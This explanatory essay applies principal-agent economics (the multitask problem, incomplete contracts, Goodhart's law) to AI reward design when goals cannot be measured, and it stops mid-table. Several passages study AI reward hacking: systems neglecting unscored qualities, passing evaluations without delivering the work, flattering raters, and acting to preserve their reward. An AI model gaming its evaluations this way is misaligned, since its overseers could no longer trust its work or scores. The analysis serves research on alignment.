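# What can be delegated to AI when important goals cannot be observed or measured

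## What makes a goal unobservable or unmeasurable?

Delegation means giving a task, and the choices within it, to another person or system to carry out on one's behalf. Economists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who acts the agent, and they have long studied how a principal can achieve her goals when she cannot watch everything the agent does. In artificial intelligence (AI), the principal is usually a designer or user, and the agent is an AI system. Designers shape the system mostly through training, in which people or programs score its behaviour and an algorithm adjusts the system to raise the scores. Training can therefore use only what somebody can observe and turn into a score. Much of what people want from a task cannot be observed or scored, and some of the obstacles are much easier than others to remove with more money or time.

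*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) divides delegation into three steps. The principal works out her goals, she conveys them to the agent, and the agent turns them into actions. She delegates because the agent knows more, has greater abilities or has time to spare. The agent needs some freedom of action to be useful, but that freedom also leaves room for results she does not want.

A car with a rattle is an ordinary case. The owner leaves it at a garage, and some of what she wants is easy to score: the rattle has gone, the car was ready by five, the bill matched the quote. She also wants a correct diagnosis, which is much harder to score. Did the car need a new suspension arm, or would tightening a bolt have done? Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the garage as an example, borrowed from earlier work in economics: anyone can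 count completed repairs, while the reliability of a mechanic's diagnosis is hard to measure. (Paying for the countable part can also damage the rest, an effect known as the multitask problem.)

### How a score shapes a system

Suppose the garage trains an AI system to diagnose faults. It could use supervised learning, which pairs each recording of an engine with a label, the fault that a mechanic eventually found. As Goodman (2021) explains in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, the algorithm measures the gap between the model's output and the recorded answer, then adjusts the model to shrink the gap. The garage could instead ask people to rate the system's advice. Since nobody can rate everything, some methods train a second model to predict how the raters would have judged the rest. The garage could also use automatic checks, such as a program that tests whether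 a warning light has gone out. Or the designers could write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what the system does or brings about, and let the system find by trial and error which actions score highest. Goodman stresses that all these methods reduce the good and bad aspects of a result to a single number.

Suppose a system receives a reward of 1 if the rattle stops and 0 if it does not. It recommends tightening the bolt for one customer and a new $400 arm for another with the same fault, and the rattle stops both times. Both recommendations earn 1, so the algorithm gives them the same credit. If a quality can change while the score stays the same, it has no direct effect on the adjustment that training makes. It may still have an indirect effect, because honest diagnosis may go along with something that does earn a score, or because habits formed on scored cases may carry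 over to others. Human ratings have the same problem, since a rater who cannot tell a necessary part from an unnecessary one is rating how convincing the diagnosis looks.

### Six obstacles to scoring a goal

Sometimes nobody sees the outcome. A company that uses a program to screen job applicants learns how the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejects would have performed. At some expense, it can hire a random sample of the people the program rejects to estimate how often the program errs, but it still won't know how any particular person it turns away would have performed.

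In other cases, one party sees the outcome but cannot prove it. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture (Hart, 2017), describes American contracts with private prison companies. These contracts specify food, hygiene and health care in detail, but Hart and two colleagues argue that they leave serious gaps over the guards' use of force and the quality of staff. A prisoner may know that a guard used more force than necessary, but have no proof beyond his own word. Cameras and inspectors would help, so spending more money would solve part of this problem too. It would help less when the user of an AI system knows that a summary of her own views is subtly wrong, because the developer receives, at most, a complaint it cannot check.

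An outcome can also come too late. A social media company can see within seconds whether a user clicked on an item in her news feed, but it needs months or years to learn whether the feed keeps her on the network. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that pursuing clicks may damage this long-term engagement. By the time the company learns the outcome, the feed has shown her thousands of other items and the company has probably replaced the algorithm. Waiting therefore helps only if records link the outcome to the original decision and the lesson still applies.

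Rare failures are hard to measure mostly because there are too few of them to count. Suppose a sound method of repairing brakes fails once in 10,000 jobs, a careless one fails twice, and a garage does 2,000 such jobs a year. The garage will then see no failures in about 82 years out of 100 with the sound method, and in about 67 with the careless one. One year without failures is therefore almost no evidence of which method the garage uses. If a thousand garages using the same method pool their records, they can expect about 200 failures a year with the sound method and 400 with the careless one, which is a clear difference. Waiting longer or pooling more records solves the problem, provided that the cases really are alike. Rare diseases and serious road accidents pose the same difficulty with more at stake.

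Other outcomes could be checked, but at a price nobody wants to pay. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) lists this among the standard explanations for gaps in contracts, since a court has to understand the terms and verify what happened before it can enforce anything. A second mechanic could examine every suspension arm that the first one condemned, but a checker who knows as much as the agent charges accordingly, so the checks may cost more than the delegation saves. Sampling reduces the expense. If a second opinion costs $80, checking one job in twenty adds an average of $4 per job and gives the garage a sound score, though one based on few jobs.

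Finally, people may disagree about what counts as success. For example, an employer may want a program to select candidates fairly, but its staff may disagree about what fairness requires. Spending more money and time on measurement can inform their argument but not settle it.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists call a fact observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider with the power to enforce the deal, typically a court. Aghion and Holden (2011), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, give the example of a good whose qualities third parties cannot verify. The buyer and seller cannot write those qualities into an enforceable contract.

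Tirole gives the example of a research unit whose contract with a customer promises it 80 for a useful invention. The invention turns out to be worth 100 to the customer. Both parties can see that it is useful, but a court cannot, because nobody could describe the invention before it existed. The customer can therefore refuse it, act as though it were worthless, and renegotiate. If the two then split the gains evenly, the customer pays 50 instead of 80. Tirole sees a similar difficulty behind the patent system. A prize equal to an invention's social value would avoid the monopoly that a patent gives, but somebody would have to judge that value, and people do not trust a judge to do it well.

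In theory, a contract can make the parties reveal what they both know. Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole that does this, using the example of a coal mine that supplies a power plant. Both sides know the mine's costs, and the contract pays the mine more when they are higher, so the manager has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose her true cost is 60 and she announces 100. The plant may challenge her by naming 60. She then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered a price of 80, halfway between the two figures. She would make 20 at that price, so she accepts, which shows that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If her cost really were 100, she would lose money at 80, so she would refuse and the plant would pay a fine instead. A manager who foresees this announces her true cost. However, eighteen years after the scheme was published, Hart knew of no contract that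 used one like it. He concluded that the parties to real contracts are not fully rational. He also mentions the objection that the mechanism can fail if there are small gaps in what the two sides know in common.

In AI training, the process that computes the score plays the role of the court. A fact cannot affect training unless it reaches that process in a reliable form, even if it is obvious to a user. AI researchers therefore call a result verifiable when a program or a third party can check it reliably, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language. Training can tolerate less reliable evidence than a court can, because it averages over many cases instead of having to decide each one on its evidence. Raters who are right 70% of the time can still supply a useful signal if their mistakes are random. If their mistakes lean one way, for example towards confident-sounding advice, more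 ratings reinforce the error.

This distinction divides the six obstacles into two groups. A goal is unobservable when nobody sees whether it succeeded, or sees it too late or too rarely to use in training. A goal is unmeasurable when people may well see or sense success but cannot score it reliably, because proof is lacking, checking is too expensive, or people disagree about the standard.

### Incomplete contracts and misspecified rewards

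Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, connect the two fields. They start from the complete contingent contract, an ideal agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. A reward function is meant to be equally complete. Real contracts are incomplete, and the two scholars match the reasons for this with reasons why designers write rewards that differ from what they want.

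| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: designers overlook side effects |
| Thinking and drafting cost too much | Engineering and design cost too much |
| Non-contractibility: the parties cannot describe something, or cannot verify it to the enforcer | Non-implementability: the reward depends on a learning problem that nobody has solved |
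| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party to fill gaps if a dispute arises | Designers expect a third party to fill gaps |
| Strategic behaviour, such as keeping information private | Designers hide information from the system on purpose; a system acts to preserve its present reward |

To illustrate bounded rationality, they use an example from AI safety research. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, but on the job a vase stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it ignores the vase. Anyone can see a broken vase, and the designers can add a penalty once they think of it. An overlooked goal is therefore a different problem from one that can't be measured, and it is usually easier to fix, although the next overlooked object could be anything.

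The row on non-contractibility is the loosest match. A court that cannot verify a fact lacks evidence, whereas a designer facing an unsolved learning problem may have plenty of evidence but lack a technique for learning from it. Better techniques do arrive. For example, a program that learns to recognise cracked porcelain makes it possible to base a reward on that damage. But no algorithm can supply evidence that was never produced, such as the work record of an applicant whom nobody hired.

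Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system becomes more like a human agent with interests of her own once its written reward departs from what its designer values. Although the system has only the goal its designer gave it, it can then earn reward in ways that harm the designer's interests, much as an employee might benefit at an employer's expense. They regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, and want designers to plan for them.

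### When people dispute the goal

Both columns of the table assume that somebody knows what she wants, and medicine shows how large that assumption is. *A Tale of Two Deficits* (Chen 2019) describes a long dispute over the meaning of health. The philosopher Christopher Boorse defines health as normal biological functioning, or the absence of disease, which science can establish without value judgements. The constitution of the World Health Organization sets a much higher standard of complete physical, mental and social well-being. Suppose a drug brings a patient's blood pressure down to normal but leaves her too tired to see her friends. The treatment has worked by Boorse's definition, but has at least partly failed by the WHO's. Measuring her blood pressure and tiredness perfectly would not settle which verdict is right. Chen adopts a conception of health that includes both definitions.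 That is reasonable for a doctor, but a training score must also specify how much of one kind of health is worth giving up for the other, and Chen's definition does not.

Goodman thinks no correct rate exists for some choices. He builds on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. He tests for such a choice by asking whether it would stay hard for somebody who knew everything relevant to it. Picking an investment fails the test, since perfect foresight would settle it.

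Chang's own example is a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. The eater has tried both and finds neither better. She may also prefer pie with cream to plain pie, yet not find pie with cream better than the sorbet. In that case the plain pie and the sorbet are not equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options would make it better than the other. Numbers cannot reproduce this pattern. If the pie and the sorbet had different scores, one would count as better, and if both scored 7, pie with cream would have to score higher than the sorbet. A reward function gives each option a single number, so it must misdescribe options that are on a par.

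Goodman's practical example is fairness in hiring. One definition of fairness requires that men and women have the same chance of selection. Another requires that qualified men and qualified women have the same chance. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a program that picks exactly the qualified people satisfies the second definition but violates the first. Goodman cites a mathematical result that several such conditions generally cannot all be met at once, and infers that the definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one.

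That inference goes further than the mathematics, which shows that there is a conflict but not whether one side of it is right. The dessert argument is open to doubt too. The eater's sense of her own taste may be too imprecise to detect what the cream adds, in which case the options could be equal, or nearly so, without her knowing it. Goodman's conclusion also leaves more room for delegation than his title suggests. He accepts that an AI system can apply a conception of fairness once people have committed to it, but in his view they cannot delegate the commitment itself.

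A group may lack a consistent ranking of outcomes even when each member has a clear one. Korinek and Balwit recall Condorcet's observation that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Kenneth Arrow's proof that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent social ranking. They recommend working with the comparisons on which people agree. If nearly everyone puts A above both B and C, designers can train a system to choose A even without knowing how B compares with C. People tend to agree on fewer comparisons as the group grows. A system that faces only B and C will still do something, so any number its designers assign to that pair expresses their own preference.

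## Why does rewarding the measurable part of a task damage the rest?

Training doesn't directly improve a quality that earns no score, but that alone wouldn't make the quality worse. The damage usually comes when the scored and unscored parts of a task compete for something limited, such as a worker's time. Rewarding the scored part then draws effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the standard account of this multitask problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of performance and workers who respond strongly to bonuses.

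### A teacher paid by test scores

One well-known example comes from an American debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing. Some teachers cheated, including one in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography students answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating.

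In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which nothing measures. The test score equals her effort on basic skills plus luck. The school pays her a fixed salary plus a bonus for each point. She dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck is worth less to her than its average amount. The school must raise her fixed salary to make up the difference.

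The school sets the bonus, and the teacher then chooses how much effort to put into each part of her job. She works on basic skills until the extra bonus is no longer worth the added tiredness and lost time. Teaching thinking skills earns her no bonus, so she stops when more effort would become a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, so a teacher on a flat salary still teaches some thinking skills because she wants to. A bonus for drill can reduce this voluntary effort. If an extra hour of drill leaves her too tired to lead a class discussion, she will hold fewer discussions even though nobody has penalised them.

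The best bonus makes the total gain to the school and the teacher as large as possible. Writing it as α, Holmstrom and Milgrom find:

α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits to the school of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₁ is how quickly the teacher's cost of extra effort on basic skills rises as she does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same for thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much a unit of effort on one task raises her cost of extra effort on the other. It is positive if the tasks compete and negative if work on one makes the other easier. The teacher's aversion to risk is r, and σ² is the variance in the score due to luck.

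The numerator is the net benefit of another unit of drill. Each unit displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of effort on thinking skills, each worth B₂, so the school subtracts that loss. The denominator reduces the bonus further to allow for risk. The expression in brackets is how much the school must raise the bonus to get one more unit of drill, after the teacher has adjusted her other effort.

Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, and rσ² is 0.5. If the tasks compete, with C₁₂ = 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375, so the best bonus is about 0.36. The table compares this with the other cases and with a test that involves no luck.

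| How the two tasks interact | C₁₂ | Best bonus, noisy test | Best bonus, perfectly accurate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Compete | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Help each other | −0.5 | 1.09 | 1.50 |

When the tasks compete, the best bonus is half as large, even if the test is perfectly accurate. A better test of basic skills therefore solves only part of the problem, because the school still has no test of thinking skills. If the tasks help each other, perhaps because reading practice also improves students' arguments, the bonus improves both skills, so the school should pay more than basic skills alone are worth.

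The best bonus can even be negative. If thinking skills were three times as valuable and the tasks competed as before, the formula would give a bonus of −0.36 with the noisy test, which is a fine for good results. But a teacher who can lower her students' scores with no downside for herself would do so to avoid the fine. The school then does best to offer no bonus, even if the test reliably measures something it wants.

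### When even a small bonus is too much

The effect is strongest when a worker can move effort freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home remodeling contractor. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Suppose a job done without care is worthless even if it finishes on time. On a fixed fee, the contractor willingly does a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he divides it as the owner wishes. If the owner adds any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the contractor earns more by putting all his effort into that. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

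This might explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and check its quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a competing explanation: homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel a deadline clause anyway.

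Fast-food chains are another example. When the two economists wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept everything else, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically received no bonus on sales or profits. In the model, the franchisee also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value, so strong rewards for this month's sales don't tempt her to neglect it. A company manager given the same rewards would have good reason to let the equipment and the restaurant's reputation decline. The pattern fits the theory well, but other differences between owners and managers may contribute to it.

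### When the measure counts the wrong cases

Effort can also go to the right task in the wrong circumstances. The economist George Baker modeled this in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the agent knows things about each case that the principal doesn't, and the performance measure doesn't track the true value of work from case to case, so the agent works hardest where the measure responds most. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the principal does best with weaker incentives than the simpler theory recommends.

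In a 1994 paper, Baker and colleagues described how paying mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs they need. In an invented example, half the cars need a new part, and only the mechanic can tell which. Effort of e on a car costs him e²/2. Each unit of effort is worth 1 on a car that needs the part and nothing on a car that doesn't. A bonus of b per unit leads him to put effort b into every car, so the average net gain per car is b/2 − b²/2. The best bonus is 0.5, which yields a gain of 0.125. If the garage could pay only for necessary repairs, it would offer 1 and the gain would be 0.25. If an unnecessary repair did as much harm as a necessary one did good, the best bonus would be zero.

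In this example, the garage counts every repair correctly, and the mechanic has only one kind of work to do. The loss arises because useless repairs raise the count as much as useful ones.

### The same argument for AI systems

Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward while failing at what the reward was meant to capture. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, preprint, March 2026) derives a form of it from the multitask model. The paper assumes that an AI system's output has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that it has limited resources to divide among the qualities.

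In Wang and Huang's model, the system behaves as if it gave each quality a weight, though they don't claim that it has such weights inside it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system's behaviour follows the score instead of the principal's real aims. An unscored quality has a weight of (1 − λ)w, where w is how much the principal values it. A scored quality has a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the reward it earns. Wang and Huang treat λ as a description of behaviour, which researchers could estimate by comparing what the system does when it is being evaluated with what it does when it isn't.

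Suppose an AI system writes software, and tests check whether the code works but nobody scores whether other programmers can read it. The customer values the two qualities equally, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The ideal is to spend 0.5 on each, for a total value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.41. Now suppose half of the system's behaviour follows the score, so λ is 0.5, and working code earns a reward of 1. The weights are then 1 for working code and 0.5 for readability. Because of the square roots, the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, or 0.8 to 0.2. Total value falls to √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.34, a loss of about 5%.

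If nine tenths of the behaviour follows the score, readability gets only 1% of the effort and total value falls to 1.09, a loss of 23%. The loss can't get much larger in this example, because working code that nobody can read is still worth 1. Under other assumptions, the loss can be unlimited.

Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 generalises the result to every case where λ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and some quality goes unscored. In these cases, the principal ends up with less than the ideal, and unscored qualities never receive more than their ideal share of effort. The second claim holds because the system's weights favour every scored quality over every unscored one more than the principal's weights do. If an unscored quality received more than its ideal effort, every scored quality would too, which is impossible because total effort is fixed.

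They also propose a distortion index, which divides the weight a quality has in the system's behaviour by the weight the principal gives it. In the software example, the index is 1 for working code and 0.5 for readability. Human contracts rarely allow this calculation. AI developers, however, often use a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings, and can compute how strongly its output responds to each quality. This could show them which qualities are at risk before they release the system. The index predicts flattery if raters struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake, because the reward model will then overvalue users' satisfaction relative to accuracy. It predicts padding if longer answers earn higher ratings.

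The index is useful for comparing qualities, but its absolute level does not show whether a quality receives too little effort. Wang and Huang say that a scored quality does if its index is below 1. Suppose the reward for working code falls from 1 to 0.5. The index for working code is then 0.75, yet working code still receives 0.69 of the effort, well above the ideal 0.5, because the index for readability is even lower. Calculating the index also requires estimating how much the principal values each quality, which is hardest for the qualities that nobody can measure.

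Wang and Huang's argument about overall scores is weaker. They say a single judgement of the finished work can't cover every quality, because one number provides only one dimension of feedback and leaves nearly everything else uncontrolled. But a single number can cover every quality if it changes by the right amount when each one changes. In the example, a system that maximised the customer's true total value, √e₁ + √e₂, would divide its effort equally and lose nothing. Real overall scores often don't meet this condition.

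Under the theorem, the damage can be small when effort on one quality also improves another, as Wang and Huang acknowledge. Suppose each unit of effort on working code also counts as a quarter of a unit towards readability, perhaps because well-organised code is easier to debug and to read. With λ at 0.9, the system now puts all its effort into working code. Total value is 1.50, against a best possible 1.53, so the loss is about 2% instead of 23%. The preprint proposes experiments to measure such effects but reports none, so it doesn't establish how large the loss is for any real system.

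### Weakening the reward or leaving it out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude from the multitask model that when important parts of a task can't be rewarded, a designer may do better to reward the measurable part less strongly than she could, or not at all. Their example is a self-driving car, where a strong reward for speed might outweigh a weaker and less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

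The software example supports the advice. Halving the reward for working code raises total value from 1.34 to 1.39. Removing the reward leaves the two qualities with equal weights, so the system divides its effort equally and total value returns to 1.41. But this works only because the part of the system's behaviour that doesn't follow the score already gives both qualities their proper weight. If λ were 1, removing the reward would leave both weights at zero, and the system would have no reason to work on either quality. Likewise, a fixed salary works for the teacher only because she already wants to teach thinking skills.

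Removing the reward also does more harm than the example suggests. Wang and Huang fix the total amount of effort, so the reward only changes how that effort is divided. A teacher's bonus also makes her work harder, and a school that abolishes the bonus loses that extra work. In AI training, the reward is often how the system learns the skill, which neither model includes. A system that had never received any feedback on whether its code ran would probably write bad code, readable or not. Removing the reward is therefore safer for a system that is already competent and has good habits than for one still learning the task.

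Another way to direct effort is to remove the temptations that compete with the hard-to-measure task. An employer can safely let a salesperson on commission take personal calls, because she loses sales while she is on the phone. An official on a fixed salary loses no pay by taking them, so his employer has more reason to ban them. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the rigid rules of bureaucracies can therefore be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. (They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.) A designer can similarly limit which actions an AI system may take, if she knows which ones to forbid.

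### What does an AI system run short of?

An AI system doesn't get tired, so a limited resource other than effort must take the place of the teacher's effort. Wang and Huang point to computation, which is finite whenever a system produces an answer. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a similar model, in which an AI agent divides a fixed computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For instance, the agent might use capacity to pass performance evaluations without delivering the software the customer wanted.

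Spending more money can relax the limit on computation. If the software system's budget rises from 1 to 4, effort still divides 80 to 20, and total value is still 5% below the ideal. But readability now gets 0.8 units of effort, more than it would have received under the ideal split of the smaller budget. The theorem implies only that an unscored quality gets less effort than it would under the best use of the same resources. It doesn't imply that the quality gets worse as systems become more powerful.

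Other conflicts remain however much computation a system has. A short answer can't include every qualification, and a car can't both take a gap in traffic and leave it for someone else. The system's abilities can also create conflicts. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) studies limits on the combinations of qualities a model can produce, and compares them with the way a human worker's effort on one task can make another harder or easier. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a mathematical term discourages a language model from concentrating entirely on the highest-scoring answers, which limits how far it can pursue a reward, somewhat as fatigue limits a worker.

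Baker's problem gets worse when acting takes little effort. The mechanic spends some energy on every unnecessary repair, which limits how many he does. A system that could recommend repairs with almost no effort would not have that limit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. An AI system has no income to worry about, so r in the bonus formula would be zero, but the last column of the table shows that competition between the tasks still halves the best bonus.

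### The dispute over the comparison with employees

Some scholars doubt that a theory of wages explains much about AI systems, which are not paid. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that pay and penalties work on a person's self-interest, which an AI system may not have. Designers could perhaps give a system an interest in its own resources, but Kolt notes that this would create the conflict of interest they wanted to avoid. He adds that many failures come from a lack of competence. A customer service system may misstate company policy because the situation is unfamiliar, and no incentive would make it more capable.

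*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that incentive pay would not help here, but finds that the losses remain even when interests don't conflict. A system told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved because its objective includes speed and omits the rest of the task. This is a multitask problem, even though no wages are involved. The system may also act on a seller's web page that its principal never saw and would not have trusted, which is an information problem that a different reward might not solve.

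Korinek and Balwit see a deeper equivalence between employees and AI systems. An employer can't reprogram a worker to enjoy hard work, so she uses incentives instead, much as programmers work around the limitations of the software they build on. People's goals are also less fixed than economic models suggest, since parents and military leaders try to change the goals of those in their charge. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that the economists' assumption of an agent that maximises something suits AI systems better than people, because developers train these systems to optimise an objective. That is persuasive about training, but a trained system may optimise poorly in unfamiliar situations, like Kolt's incompetent customer service system.

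Researchers also disagree about how much harm the economic theory should lead us to expect. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, leading to a slow catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that such a disaster doesn't fit the large literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, quotes Hanson's example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. Hanson thinks it far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable agents, and suspects the child would do better.

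Carlier and Davidson consulted several economists for *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and concluded that this literature provides little evidence for either side. Its usual measure of failure is the agency rent, roughly the extra benefit that an agent can extract because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. Christiano told them that he expects AI systems to accumulate rents of ordinary size until people have a smaller share of influence over the future, even if people are richer than before. Models of a single delegated task don't cover what agents later do with their gains.

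The models also rarely describe a principal who is less capable than her agent. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a case where she doesn't, loosely based on an example in a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A principal rewards a system for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture the gas, unaware that it could earn the same reward through a chemical reaction that would kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion follows so immediately, and warned against treating their absence from the literature as evidence that they can't happen. One commenter replied that real agency relations are full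 of things principals don't know, so economists would have had reason to study the matter if their simpler models had explained real cases badly.

Carlier and Davidson are less troubled than Kolt by the absence of wages, since computing power or another resource that the system can use could replace wages in a model. They also mention the researcher Ben Garfinkel's argument against Christiano that people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder since the industrial revolution, yet life has generally improved. This fits the software system with the larger budget, where the neglected quality improved but stayed below its ideal. The historical record is weaker evidence about systems much more capable than the people who supervise them, since it contains few such cases.

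The multitask model shares the limitation that Garrett described. The school in the example knows that thinking skills matter and that drill will displace them, so it can reduce the bonus in advance. But a designer who has never thought of a quality cannot include it in Wang and Huang's index or weaken the rewards that compete with it.

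## How large can the damage become?

When a reward leaves out a quality, the damage may be modest, as with the working but unreadable code, or it may have no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when each happens in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and gives a robot (their word for any AI system) a reward that mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on one limited resource. The robot gradually changes the world until the reward is as high as possible.

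### A feed rewarded for two qualities out of four

Their example is a system that chooses what a social network shows people. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality.

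Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The table shows what happens as the system raises the two rewarded attributes together.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
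| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Because of the squares, raising an attribute takes more attention the higher it already is. At the start, a small amount of attention raises revenue seven times as much as it would raise diversity, so moving attention towards revenue increases total value. At 5 each, the same attention raises either one equally. Moving more attention to revenue after that lowers total value, and the last step does the most harm, raising the reward by 0.14 while lowering total value by 1.86. A designer who watched only the reward would miss this loss, because the reward rises at every step.

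### Why the loss can be unlimited

A state of the world s has L attributes, and the reward depends on J of them, where J < L. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Both C(s) and the person's utility U(s) increase with every attribute, and the reward increases with each of the J attributes it depends on. Attribute k can't fall below its floor, bₖ.

Under Theorem 1, if the world settles at a final state s*, every attribute k that the reward omits ends at its floor, so s*ₖ = bₖ. Otherwise the robot could increase the reward by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise a rewarded one, so s* would not be final. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad for the person. If a feed began with 10 for diversity and nothing for the other attributes, the same optimisation would raise its value to the person from 10 to 14.14.

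Theorem 2 gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. For every utility level u, however low, the possible states with U(s) ≥ u must form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Complete optimisation of any incomplete reward then eventually leaves the person with utility u or less, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

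The proof uses the set of all possible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest reward. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an omitted attribute and raise a rewarded one. The new state has a higher reward than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set, where utility is below u. A robot that optimises completely will therefore end up outside too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set isn't compact for some u, there is an incomplete reward that a robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

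The feed can't illustrate an unlimited loss because the square of a negative number is positive, so a very negative attribute would use up attention instead of freeing it. Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 2, and only a earns a reward. Both start at 0. Lowering b to −1 allows a to rise to 0.58, and lowering b to −10 allows a to rise to 0.9993. However far b falls, a never reaches 1, so the robot can always raise a by lowering b further. The total, a + b, is about −9 when b is −10 and about −999 when b is −1,000.

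### What limits the loss

The proof requires that the attributes compete, that the robot optimises completely, and that the omitted attribute can fall very low. If any of these conditions does not hold, the loss is much smaller.

Suppose the network had a rule that diversity and well-being could not fall below 4. Full optimisation of the feed would then leave revenue and engagement at 5.83 each, for a total of 19.66, which is nearly the best possible. Any floor above 1 would leave the network better off than it was at the start. The rule works only if somebody can tell when well-being has reached the floor, which is easier than scoring it precisely but impossible for a goal that nobody can observe.

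Attributes that rise together have a similar effect. If each unit of engagement quality brought at least half a unit each of diversity and well-being, perhaps because good conversations need varied content and a healthy community, the system could not remove the omitted attributes completely. Full optimisation would end at 18.07.

The designers could also require the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that with a suitable reward, every gain in reward is then a gain in utility. In the feed example, however, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the system could do nothing useful. It is also hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. (Another remedy is to change the reward as the world changes.)

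### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, which Keith Hoskin later reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimising the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

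*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) refines this into four outcomes. It defines the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and examines what happens to G when M is extremely high.

| Outcome | What happens as the measure rises |
|---|---|
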